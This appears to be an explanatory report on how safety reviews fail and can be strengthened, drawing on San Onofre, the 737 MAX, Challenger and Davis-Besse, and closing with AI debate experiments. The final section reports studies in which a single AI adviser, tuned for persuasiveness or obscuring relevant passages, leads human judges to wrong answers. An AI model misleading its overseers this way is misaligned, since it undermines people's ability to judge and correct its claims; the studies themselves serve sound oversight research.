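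In October 2015, the NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* found Edison's conclusion that it needed no amendment consistent with the rule. An investigation had also failed to substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee wilfully withheld information from inspectors. But because the plant had closed, the NRC chose not to do the further work needed to establish whether the omissions the inspector general found were violations.

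### Would an amendment review have found the flaw?

NRC officials disagreed about whether a full review would have caught the problem. The former head of the agency's western region said the generators as designed were "basically unlicensable". He thought reviewers would have questioned the void fraction, because Edison's acceptance criterion was 95 percent and no other plant was above 90. The region's deputy head in 2014 doubted this. He said the NRC may accept a company's result if the company explains its model, and that a reviewer would not find an error inside the model. The acting head of the reactor office also thought a review would have missed the problem.

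The first official was speaking with hindsight, and his comparison may be weaker than it sounds. Hawkins claims that San Onofre's original generators ran at about 96 percent for 28 years, and that the new ones reached 99.6 percent. If so, Edison could have told a reviewer that the plant had long experience of such conditions. But after the leak, an NRC researcher ran an independent flow model, and the results did not match Mitsubishi's. The agency could therefore have detected the modelling error if it had run the same check earlier.

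An amendment review would probably not have predicted the vibration that wore out the tubes, because the relevant experts did not expect it. But reviewers would quite likely have asked about the void fraction, and their questions might have led Mitsubishi to lower it. That would have made the vibration less likely, even if nobody understood why. If Edison had planned from the start to seek an amendment, the design team might also have considered its three options without worrying about the approval route.

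### Keeping the 737 MAX a 737

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 as a more efficient version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967. Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to move to it without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Boeing therefore had a reason to keep the changes small enough to avoid a simulator requirement, as well as below the threshold that decides which modern safety rules apply.

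A 2010 rule sets standards for the alerts that tell pilots something is wrong. Alerts must be prioritised by urgency, and designers must minimise the effects of false ones. Boeing asked to keep most of the 737's older alerting system under an exception for rules that would be impractical to meet. It argued that the extra safety would not justify the cost, since the old system had a good record and pilots already knew it. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had put the cost of full compliance at more than $10 billion. The FAA granted the exception in 2014.

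The argument was reasonable for faults that 737 pilots had met before. But it relied on the record of earlier 737s, and the MAX had a new function that could move the aircraft's nose without a command from the pilots.

That function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing discussion about what to call MCAS, published by a House of Representatives committee in 2020, record a concern that presenting it as new could mean more certification work and more training. The staff decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, which 737s already had. A Boeing employee with delegated FAA authority agreed.

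### MCAS after its first assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It would act only if the angle of the wing to the airflow and the force on the aircraft both indicated such a manoeuvre, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft needed similar help at low speed, so Boeing removed the force condition and let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. MCAS now depended on a single angle sensor, and it could activate repeatedly.

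Boeing considered the effect of the stronger version and still classed a malfunction in normal flight as "major", one step below "hazardous". That class depended on pilots recognising the problem and responding within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. Boeing's simulator tests also moved the stabiliser without reproducing the other warnings that pilots would face at the same time if an angle sensor were faulty.

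The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. In an internal survey that year of employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

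On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157.

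### The chief technical pilot

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, dealt with the FAA staff who decided how much training pilots would need. In March 2016 he asked them to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed, believing it operated only in rare conditions. That November he wrote to a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator at low speed, and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In another message that month he described his work with foreign regulators as "jedi-mind tricking" them into accepting the training the FAA had accepted. In January 2017 he again asked the FAA to leave MCAS out, saying that it operated far outside normal flight.

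Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign, that his messages concerned a malfunctioning simulator, and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat. Boeing had admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA about MCAS. Whatever Forkner knew, the staff who decided on training were working from an out-of-date description, and the FAA could reliably find that out only from Boeing.

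Boeing's broader defence was that it had followed the normal certification process, that FAA pilots had flown the final version of MCAS, and that its assumptions about pilots' reactions were standard in the industry. Much of this was true. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the rules, and the NRC said the same of Edison's decision under 50.59, but the equipment had failed in both cases.

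A fuller review had a better chance of helping with the 737 MAX than at San Onofre, because existing knowledge was enough to identify the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in October 2019 that Boeing and the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function. It thought fully informed FAA specialists would probably have demanded a separate examination, which might have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. The modern alerting rule alone might not have been enough, because clearer alerts could have helped the crews but would not have stopped MCAS.

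### Reforms since 2020

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot overpower the pilots' controls. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator.

The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and to report later design changes that materially alter what they submitted. The second requirement addresses the problem with MCAS, where the FAA's documents described an earlier version of the system. The act also tightened the rules on delegation. In 2024 the FAA adopted a rule under the act that requires large manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, with a deadline in 2027.

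Congress's main requirement on alerts barred the FAA from approving new airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. The MAX had prompted the reform, but two further versions of it were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached, so Congress exempted them. In return, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning, and to fit both to existing MAX aircraft. The compromise gave pilots some of the benefits of a modern alerting system and kept the MAX cockpits similar.

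Evidence on whether the reforms work is mixed. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against its delegated employees by reorganising their supervision. Managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees held different beliefs about the company's safety culture.

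A month earlier, a panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight, though nobody died. Factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without four bolts. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, but nobody had made one. This was a manufacturing failure, so it is little evidence about design approval, but it was also a failure of change control, because without the record nobody knew there was anything to inspect.

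Some signs are better. In January 2024 Boeing withdrew its request for a temporary exemption for an engine de-icing system that could overheat. The exemption would have relied on pilots remembering to switch the system off, and the request drew strong public criticism after the blowout. The FAA has also kept more of the important work for itself, as it did with the Boeing model it approved in August 2026. In 2022 and 2025 it renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years instead of the usual five.

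The FAA now sees more than it did in 2016, and the disclosure rule makes it riskier to leave a redesign out of the documents. It is much harder to tell whether this has made new designs safer. Fatal design errors are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence, and few new airliners have gone through the whole process since 2020.

### Warning signs a reviewer can check

One sign is that the company settled the outcome of screening before engineers finished the design. A reviewer can check whether "no approval needed" appeared in a contract, specification or sales promise before that date. She can also ask which options the engineers rejected and why. If the approval route was one of the reasons, she should ask what the team would have chosen if it hadn't been a factor. Many sound projects will show this sign, including most of the other steam generator replacements, so it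 justifies a closer look but doesn't establish fault.

A description such as "like for like", "same form, fit and function" or "an addition to the existing system" is another reason to look closely at a change. Instead of relying on it, the reviewer can ask for a table of old and new values, such as the number of tubes and the void fraction for San Onofre, or how far the stabiliser moves and how many sensors control it for the 737 MAX. She should then list every passage and method in the baseline that the change affects, and check that each appears in the screening. The NRC specialist who reviewed San Onofre's package in 2012 checked that the changes it mentioned were in the safety analysis report, but not that it mentioned every part of the report that was affected, so he missed the methods that Edison left out. The reviewer should also check whether the baseline describes the calculations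 on which the change most depends, since San Onofre's did not.

The design may also have grown after its safety assessment. The reviewer can compare the figures in the assessment with those in the version the company will install or release. A single mismatch, such as 0.6 degrees in the assessment and 2.5 in the final version, is enough to send the change back for a new assessment. The reviewer should get the final figures from the engineers who built or tested the system, because the person presenting the proposal may not know that the figures have changed.

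## How reviewers are talked round: Challenger and Davis-Besse

At San Onofre and on the 737 MAX, regulators never properly examined the part of the change that failed. In two other cases, reviewers saw the danger and objected, but were persuaded to give way. In January 1986, engineers advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. Their company reversed the advice within hours, and the seven people on board died the next day. In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for an inspection. They then let it run 47 days past their deadline, with a deep, undiscovered hole in the steel lid of its reactor.

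### A seal without a backup

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint kept the burning gas in. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the contract. Thiokol's designers expected pressure to tighten the joints, but a 1977 test showed that it bent them open. If a joint opened too far, the second ring, the backup, could lose contact with the metal.

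The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission, 1986) describes how NASA classified this joint. In 1980 NASA rated it "1R", meaning that a failure could destroy the shuttle but that the joint had a backup. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its maximum. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall removed the R, so the joint was no longer classified as having a backup.

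The joint no longer met the shuttle programme's own rule that such systems must survive one failure. An official at NASA headquarters signed a waiver of the rule on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight. Two NASA managers indicated in interviews that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official denied this.

Officially, the shuttle no longer had a dependable backup seal, but many managers still believed it did. Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the programme, told the commission he had assumed the backup would work unless the parts' dimensions happened to combine badly. Neither the new classification nor the waiver contained that qualification. Even the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with one working seal thought the joint still had two.

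### How damage became acceptable

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Thiokol later calculated that the damage could reach at most 0.090 inches and showed in a laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. In 1984 NASA accepted this margin of about 5 percent as a reason to keep flying, and later tests raised the tolerable damage to 0.125 inches. Then a flight in April 1985 came back with 0.171 inches gone from a ring in a nozzle joint, a related joint near the bottom of the booster. That ring had never sealed, and the backup ring had held even though the gas damaged it too.

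Marshall's managers concluded that the pressure in the preflight leak test had been too low to detect a bad ring, so they raised it. But the test blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and the holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. As the test pressure for nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage at those joints rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA knew that the test could cause damage but accepted this because they wanted to be sure that each ring could seal.

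In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, a formal requirement to deal with the problem before each flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required launch constraints to be reported to the programme managers above Marshall, but those managers apparently knew nothing about this one.

In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although a Thiokol team was still trying to solve it. When asked why he had proposed this, Thiokol manager Brian Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he had rejected the request. Staff nevertheless recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch.

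Warnings also got shorter as they went up the chain of command. After a flight in January 1985 at 53°F, the coldest so far, an 18-page briefing at Marshall noted that cold made gas more likely to get past the first ring. For the final review at headquarters, Marshall cut the briefing to a single chart that did not mention temperature. The chart listed the risk as acceptable partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had officially withdrawn that claim in 1982.

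### The teleconference of 27 January

Forecasters expected 26°F at launch time the next morning. At 8:45 that evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah joined a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and at the launch site in Florida. They argued that cold rubber would be slow to fill the gap as the joint opened. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the moving metal. At 75°F it had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

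NASA's managers challenged the recommendation. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had been much worse, but when asked to quantify his concern he said he couldn't. Mulloy argued that NASA had no launch limit for the temperature of the joints and had flown 24 times without one. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a limit on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April to meet it. He also cited tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device and not in a real joint. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

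The objections were partly reasonable. Thiokol had previously told NASA that the damage on the cold flight was acceptable, and its 53°F limit was the lowest temperature at which it had experience, not a measured point of failure. But the lack of data below 53°F, which made the limit look arbitrary, was an even better reason not to launch at a much lower temperature.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. According to testimony collected by the Rogers Commission, Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch with photographs and a sketch until they saw that nobody was listening. Mason asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The managers relied on the test of a ring with 0.125 inches missing and on the backup ring, and at about 11 o'clock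 Thiokol recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Normally Thiokol had to satisfy Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Boisjoly described the same reversal of the burden of proof. Nobody had announced it, and Lund said he did not recognise it until days later.

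The engineers had almost no chance of meeting the new standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof the seals would fail would have been wrong about most of them, because most of them held. The engineers could show only that the risk had risen by an unknown amount. An unknown risk is enough to stop a launch when someone has to prove the launch is safe, but not when someone has to prove it is unsafe.

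They did have better evidence than they presented. That night's discussion compared only the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damage to these joints |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. This would have been an answer to the objection that temperature didn't matter, though not proof that the seal would fail. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F when it launched. A joint in the right-hand booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

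### Poor communication or normal procedure?

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process in which vital information did not reach the people in charge. Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, at about 11:30 that night. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters, but Mulloy did not mention the O-ring argument. He testified that the issue was a matter for his own level and had been settled, and that the launch broke no formal limit. Aldrich and three other senior officials said they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything. It also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider.

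The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that supposed violations had in fact followed NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was an official procedure with its own forms and signatures. She called the underlying process the normalisation of deviance, in which people notice that something is not performing as designed, analyse it, and find a reason to accept it. The accepted result then becomes the standard for judging the next one. Each step is small and comes with an engineering argument, so the people taking it don't feel reckless. A nuclear plant's moving baseline carries a similar danger, but the rule there at least limits the size of each step.

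The commission's own evidence partly supports Vaughan. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the O-ring damage, along with their conclusion that it was safe to keep flying, and headquarters let the flights continue. This casts some doubt on the managers' claim, made after the accident had killed seven people, that they would have stopped the Challenger launch if they had been better informed.

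However, Marshall broke the rules by not reporting the launch constraint to the managers above it. And not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Boisjoly had warned Lund in July 1985 that it could lead to the loss of a flight, and he argued against the launch until his managers stopped listening. Vaughan's account explains well why Marshall's managers found the engineers' case weak, but the commission's account better explains why nobody outside that group got to judge it.

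### Davis-Besse: an order drafted and dropped

The lid of Davis-Besse's reactor vessel was six inches of carbon steel. Control rods passed through it inside metal tubes called nozzles. In early 2001, two reactors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina turned out to have cracks running around their nozzles. If such a crack went all the way round, pressure could shoot the nozzle out of the lid, and the reactor would start losing cooling water. In August, the NRC asked plants with a high risk of cracking to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

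By the start of November, ten of the 12 plants in the most worrying groups had inspected their nozzles or agreed to do so in time, and the NRC gave another a 19-day extension. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refuelling on 30 March 2002. It offered photographs from earlier inspections, but NRC staff found them too poor to be useful. Nozzle inspections at all six other reactors of the same make had found cracks.

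The NRC's inspector general later reconstructed what happened next in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent a draft shutdown order up the chain of command. He wrote that without the inspections the agency could not assure "adequate protection of the public health and safety". Five days later, after the agency's lawyers had found no legal objection, the order went to the commissioners for information.

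The commissioners' assistants asked why the plant would be safe on 31 December but not a few days later. The staff had no good answer, because they had chosen the date to give plants five months to book scarce inspectors and equipment. They ended up defending the date instead of the need for an inspection. Mulloy had attacked Thiokol's 53°F limit in much the same way. The exact position of almost any limit is somewhat arbitrary, so an advocate can nearly always make the limit look unreasonable by asking about a case just beyond it.

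Around 27 November a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president that the draft order had gone to the commissioners, and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. That afternoon FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F to slow any cracking, and take some extra precautions. It said it could not start refuelling sooner because its new fuel would not have arrived.

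### Two votes on two questions

The next day 12 to 16 NRC staff met. A manager first asked them to choose between the offer and the order, and three people voted for the order. He then asked whether they thought the plant would lose a nozzle or have another serious safety problem before 16 February. Everyone agreed that a lost nozzle was unlikely. The director asked the three dissenters whether they were comfortable with the outcome. They said they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent, and the director dropped the order.

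Steven Long, a risk analyst, was one of the three. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003), he told the commissioners that managers had heavily outnumbered technical reviewers at the meeting, and that the first vote had split between the two groups. He said he had agreed only that the plant was unlikely to lose a nozzle before February, not that there was no significant safety concern.

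The second question was easier for FirstEnergy. A particular accident is nearly always unlikely in any given seven weeks, even at a badly run plant. Davis-Besse's license allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, and FirstEnergy's own analysis estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking, but nobody had seen a leak. Many NRC staff told the inspector general that they would not act against a plant without absolute proof of a violation, and he found that the NRC had informally set an "unreasonably high burden". The law allowed the agency to act if it merely lacked reasonable assurance of safety.

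Long pointed out that this standard was circular, because the inspection was the only way to get the proof. He also objected that the staff had counted the added risk from 1 January to 16 February as though there had been none before. By his reckoning, applying the same analysis to the 150 days since August would not have justified waiting even until 31 December. The criterion was very loose. On the agency's figures, a lost nozzle had roughly a 3 in 1,000 chance of leading to a damaged core, so two of the country's 69 reactors of this general type could lose a nozzle every year without pushing the average risk above 1 in 10,000 per reactor, a level the NRC already tolerated.

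FirstEnergy might not have fought a shutdown order. Its president told the inspector general that he had offered to shut the plant down voluntarily by the end of the year if the NRC's technical staff remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would have been enough. The director confirmed the offer.

### What the inspection found

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Five nozzles had cracks, but only one small crack ran around a nozzle. In March, workers repairing the nozzles found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor lid beside one of them. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the cracks and eaten through all six inches of the lid's steel. Only a stainless steel lining, three-eighths of an inch thick, still held in the reactor's water. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says the lining had begun to bulge and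 crack. GAO called the damage the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

The corrosion had probably taken several years, so the delay did not cause it. An inspection in December would have found much the same hole, and the plant would have run 47 fewer days with only the lining to prevent a major leak.

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. One of the NRC's official goals at the time was to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants, and the director said it was right to consider costs as long as safety came first.

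All five commissioners rejected most of the report. In a letter released with NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003), Chairman Richard Meserve called it largely "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He said that the staff had considered costs only after agreeing that the plant was safe to run, that the August request had always allowed plants to argue for a later date, and that the order had been a precaution in case the talks failed. He also said that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and that it was unfair to judge the decision by the corrosion, which nobody had known about.

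Meserve was right that the staff had predicted the cracks well, and his complaint about hindsight is partly fair. But the agency had asked for inspections because it did not know what condition the lids were in. According to Long, FirstEnergy's risk assessment had left out four central nozzles, including the one with the crack around it and the two where corrosion had formed cavities. The agency also had clues, since GAO found that NRC inspectors at the plant had known of boric acid deposits on the lid and in clogged air monitors but had not recognised what they meant or fully reported them.

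FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid in earlier years. In 2005 the NRC fined it $5.45 million. In a January 2006 agreement with the Justice Department, the company's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements while arguing for the delay, and it agreed to pay $28 million. A jury convicted one engineering manager, David Geisen, in 2007, but two years later a panel of NRC judges overturned his ban from the industry because the agency's staff had not proved that he knew the statements were false.

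### Did the paperwork help?

| | Challenger | Davis-Besse |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the information | Thiokol's engineers and Marshall; senior managers had much less | FirstEnergy; the NRC had results from six similar reactors |
| Who had to prove what at first | Thiokol, that the booster was ready | FirstEnergy, that it could safely wait |
| Who had to prove what by the end | The engineers, that the seal would fail | NRC staff, in many of their own minds, that the plant was leaking |
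| Record of dissent | None in the signed recommendation | None from the meeting |
| Deadline | Launch the next morning | End of the year, then the arrival of new fuel |

One procedure did slow the people who wanted to launch Challenger. Marshall needed the contractor's recommendation, and Hardy would not go ahead without it. But the delay lasted only about half an hour, after which the requirement helped the case for launching, because Thiokol faxed a signed recommendation that left out its engineers' opposition. At five in the morning, Mulloy and another manager told William Lucas, Marshall's director, that the matter was settled, and Lucas saw the fax. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. The fax made the decision look better supported than it was, as the chart citing "redundancy" had done a year earlier. The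 launch constraint made no difference, because the manager who imposed it could also waive it.

The paperwork did more good at Davis-Besse, where the August request and the draft order got FirstEnergy to shut down six weeks earlier than it had wanted. But the NRC had no written guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so the staff used guidance meant for judging changes to a plant's license. By the staff's own account, the decision did not clearly meet four of the five safety principles in that guidance. GAO said the process "lacks credibility" and found that the risk estimate, though too low, still exceeded the level the NRC generally accepted.

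The borrowed guidance made a negotiated date look like the result of a safety analysis. The NRC did not write down its full reasons until December 2002, a year after the decision and nine months after workers found the hole. Meserve conceded that it should have done so sooner.

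## What makes a review harder to talk round

NRC staff had no written rule for shutting a plant down when they argued over Davis-Besse, and Thiokol's engineers had to defend a temperature limit they had proposed only that evening. Setting the criteria beforehand would have helped both groups. Organisations also use independent reviewers, people paid to argue the opposing case, protection for dissenters, and records that somebody checks later. There is decent evidence that each of these helps, but a skilled advocate can get past any one of them.

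### Criteria fixed before the case

If an organisation sets its criteria before anyone knows which proposal they will apply to, nobody can choose them to suit the proposal. Setting criteria in advance also makes it easier to refuse a proposal, because a reviewer can point to the criterion it fails and doesn't have to out-argue its advocate.

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment worked. Researchers then had to register their main outcome in advance, and only two of the 25 later trials found a benefit. The fall is so large that it probably happened partly because researchers could no longer choose an outcome after seeing the results, though other changes over the same period may also have contributed.

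Criteria still contain words that need interpreting, such as "minimal" or "significant". Splitting a hard judgement into smaller questions helps if each is easier than the original, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that experts will still disagree about some of them. An advocate can concentrate on those questions. At San Onofre, which test Edison's stress program had to pass depended on whether it counted as a new method or part of the old one.

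A numerical limit leaves less to interpret. If an advocate disputes the exact number, the reviewer's best answer is that the organisation can reconsider it later, when no proposal depends on it. She can give that answer only if the person who wants an exception cannot also grant it. This was not the case with Mulloy, who could waive his own launch constraint.

### Reviewers who do not answer to the proposer

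On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, which would control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

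NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named engineers responsible for particular systems. Since 2006, engineering, safety and medical staff at its centres have held the authority instead, and they report outside the projects they review. This is less independent than the board wanted, because the same centres run many of the projects.

The new arrangement was soon tested. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still come off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the danger was mainly to the shuttle, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this and did not appeal, and Discovery flew safely that July.

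Griffin decided to launch knowing who objected and why, whereas the senior officials above Mulloy in 1986 said they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. The independent reviewers could not stop the launch, but they made sure that Griffin, who was responsible for it, understood the disagreement. One safe flight doesn't show that his decision was right.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence that it matters who pays the reviewer. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and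 the factories began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from independence and how much from the repeat inspections. The result may also apply less well to design reviews, because judging a new design is harder than measuring smoke.

An advocate can get past independent reviewers by keeping the proposal away from them. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule to focus the work of its outside panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including reactor technologies that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The committee's chairman supports the rule, and it is reasonable to spend experts' limited time on new designs, but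 somebody must now decide what is novel. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an old system, and a committee that reviewed only novel features might never have seen it.

### Somebody whose job is to argue against

A devil's advocate is someone the organisation assigns to argue against a proposal. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of laboratory experiments found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger and colleagues, groups that used a devil's advocate also produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. However, members of the consensus groups were happier with their decision and keener to work together again, which may help explain why organisations don't use devil's advocates more.

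In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought of more and better solutions when they heard from someone who really disagreed than when they heard from a devil's advocate. Devil's advocates sometimes backfired, because listeners thought up more arguments for the view they already held. People can discount an objection if they know the speaker is playing a part. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that something similar may apply to AI systems.

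An organisation does better to find a reviewer who already doubts the proposal, and give them time and access to the data, than to assign the role of critic to whoever is free. Roger Boisjoly had been warning about the O-rings for six months before the Challenger launch, but he had only an hour or two when he needed a day with the full flight record.

### One AI adviser or two opposed ones

AI researchers have tested assigned opposition more precisely, because they can make one model argue for an answer and another argue against it. They usually compare this with a single adviser who argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The judge doesn't know whether the adviser is right, just as a reviewer who hears from only one advocate doesn't know whether that advocate is right.

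Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read. The AI advisers had the text and could quote from it, and software marked the genuine quotations. Judges got 60 percent of the questions right with no help, 78 percent with one adviser and 88 percent with two opposed advisers.

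The researchers then made the advisers more persuasive, for example by having them draft up to 16 arguments and submit the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made AI judges more accurate when two advisers argued against each other, but less accurate when there was only one. The result matters for change control because most proposals have one advocate, who will submit the most convincing draft.

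Later experiments used questions people already had opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judge factual claims about the disease in 896 sessions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, choosing participants so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

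| Questions | Accuracy without advice | With one adviser | With two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories the judges could not read (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims (2025) | 61% and 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Little-known technologies (2026) | 51% and 41% | 49% | 58% |

Where the table gives two starting figures, the first is for judges who later heard one adviser and the second is for those who heard two. In the 2026 experiment, these groups started ten points apart, so the 16-point gain with two advisers makes the method look better than the final nine-point gap does. Also, 58 percent is not much better than guessing between two answers.

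The COVID-19 experiment also shows how much harm a single adviser can do. In the 140 sessions where the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49 percent of judges still had the right answer at the end. Correct advisers did better, persuading 75 percent of the judges who started out wrong, but this was not enough to make up for the harm done by incorrect advisers.

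An adviser can mislead a judge by hiding the evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with human advisers in which many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant passages. An opponent with the same documents can point these passages out. The verified quotations in the 2024 experiment may have had a similar effect, which may be why even one adviser helped there.

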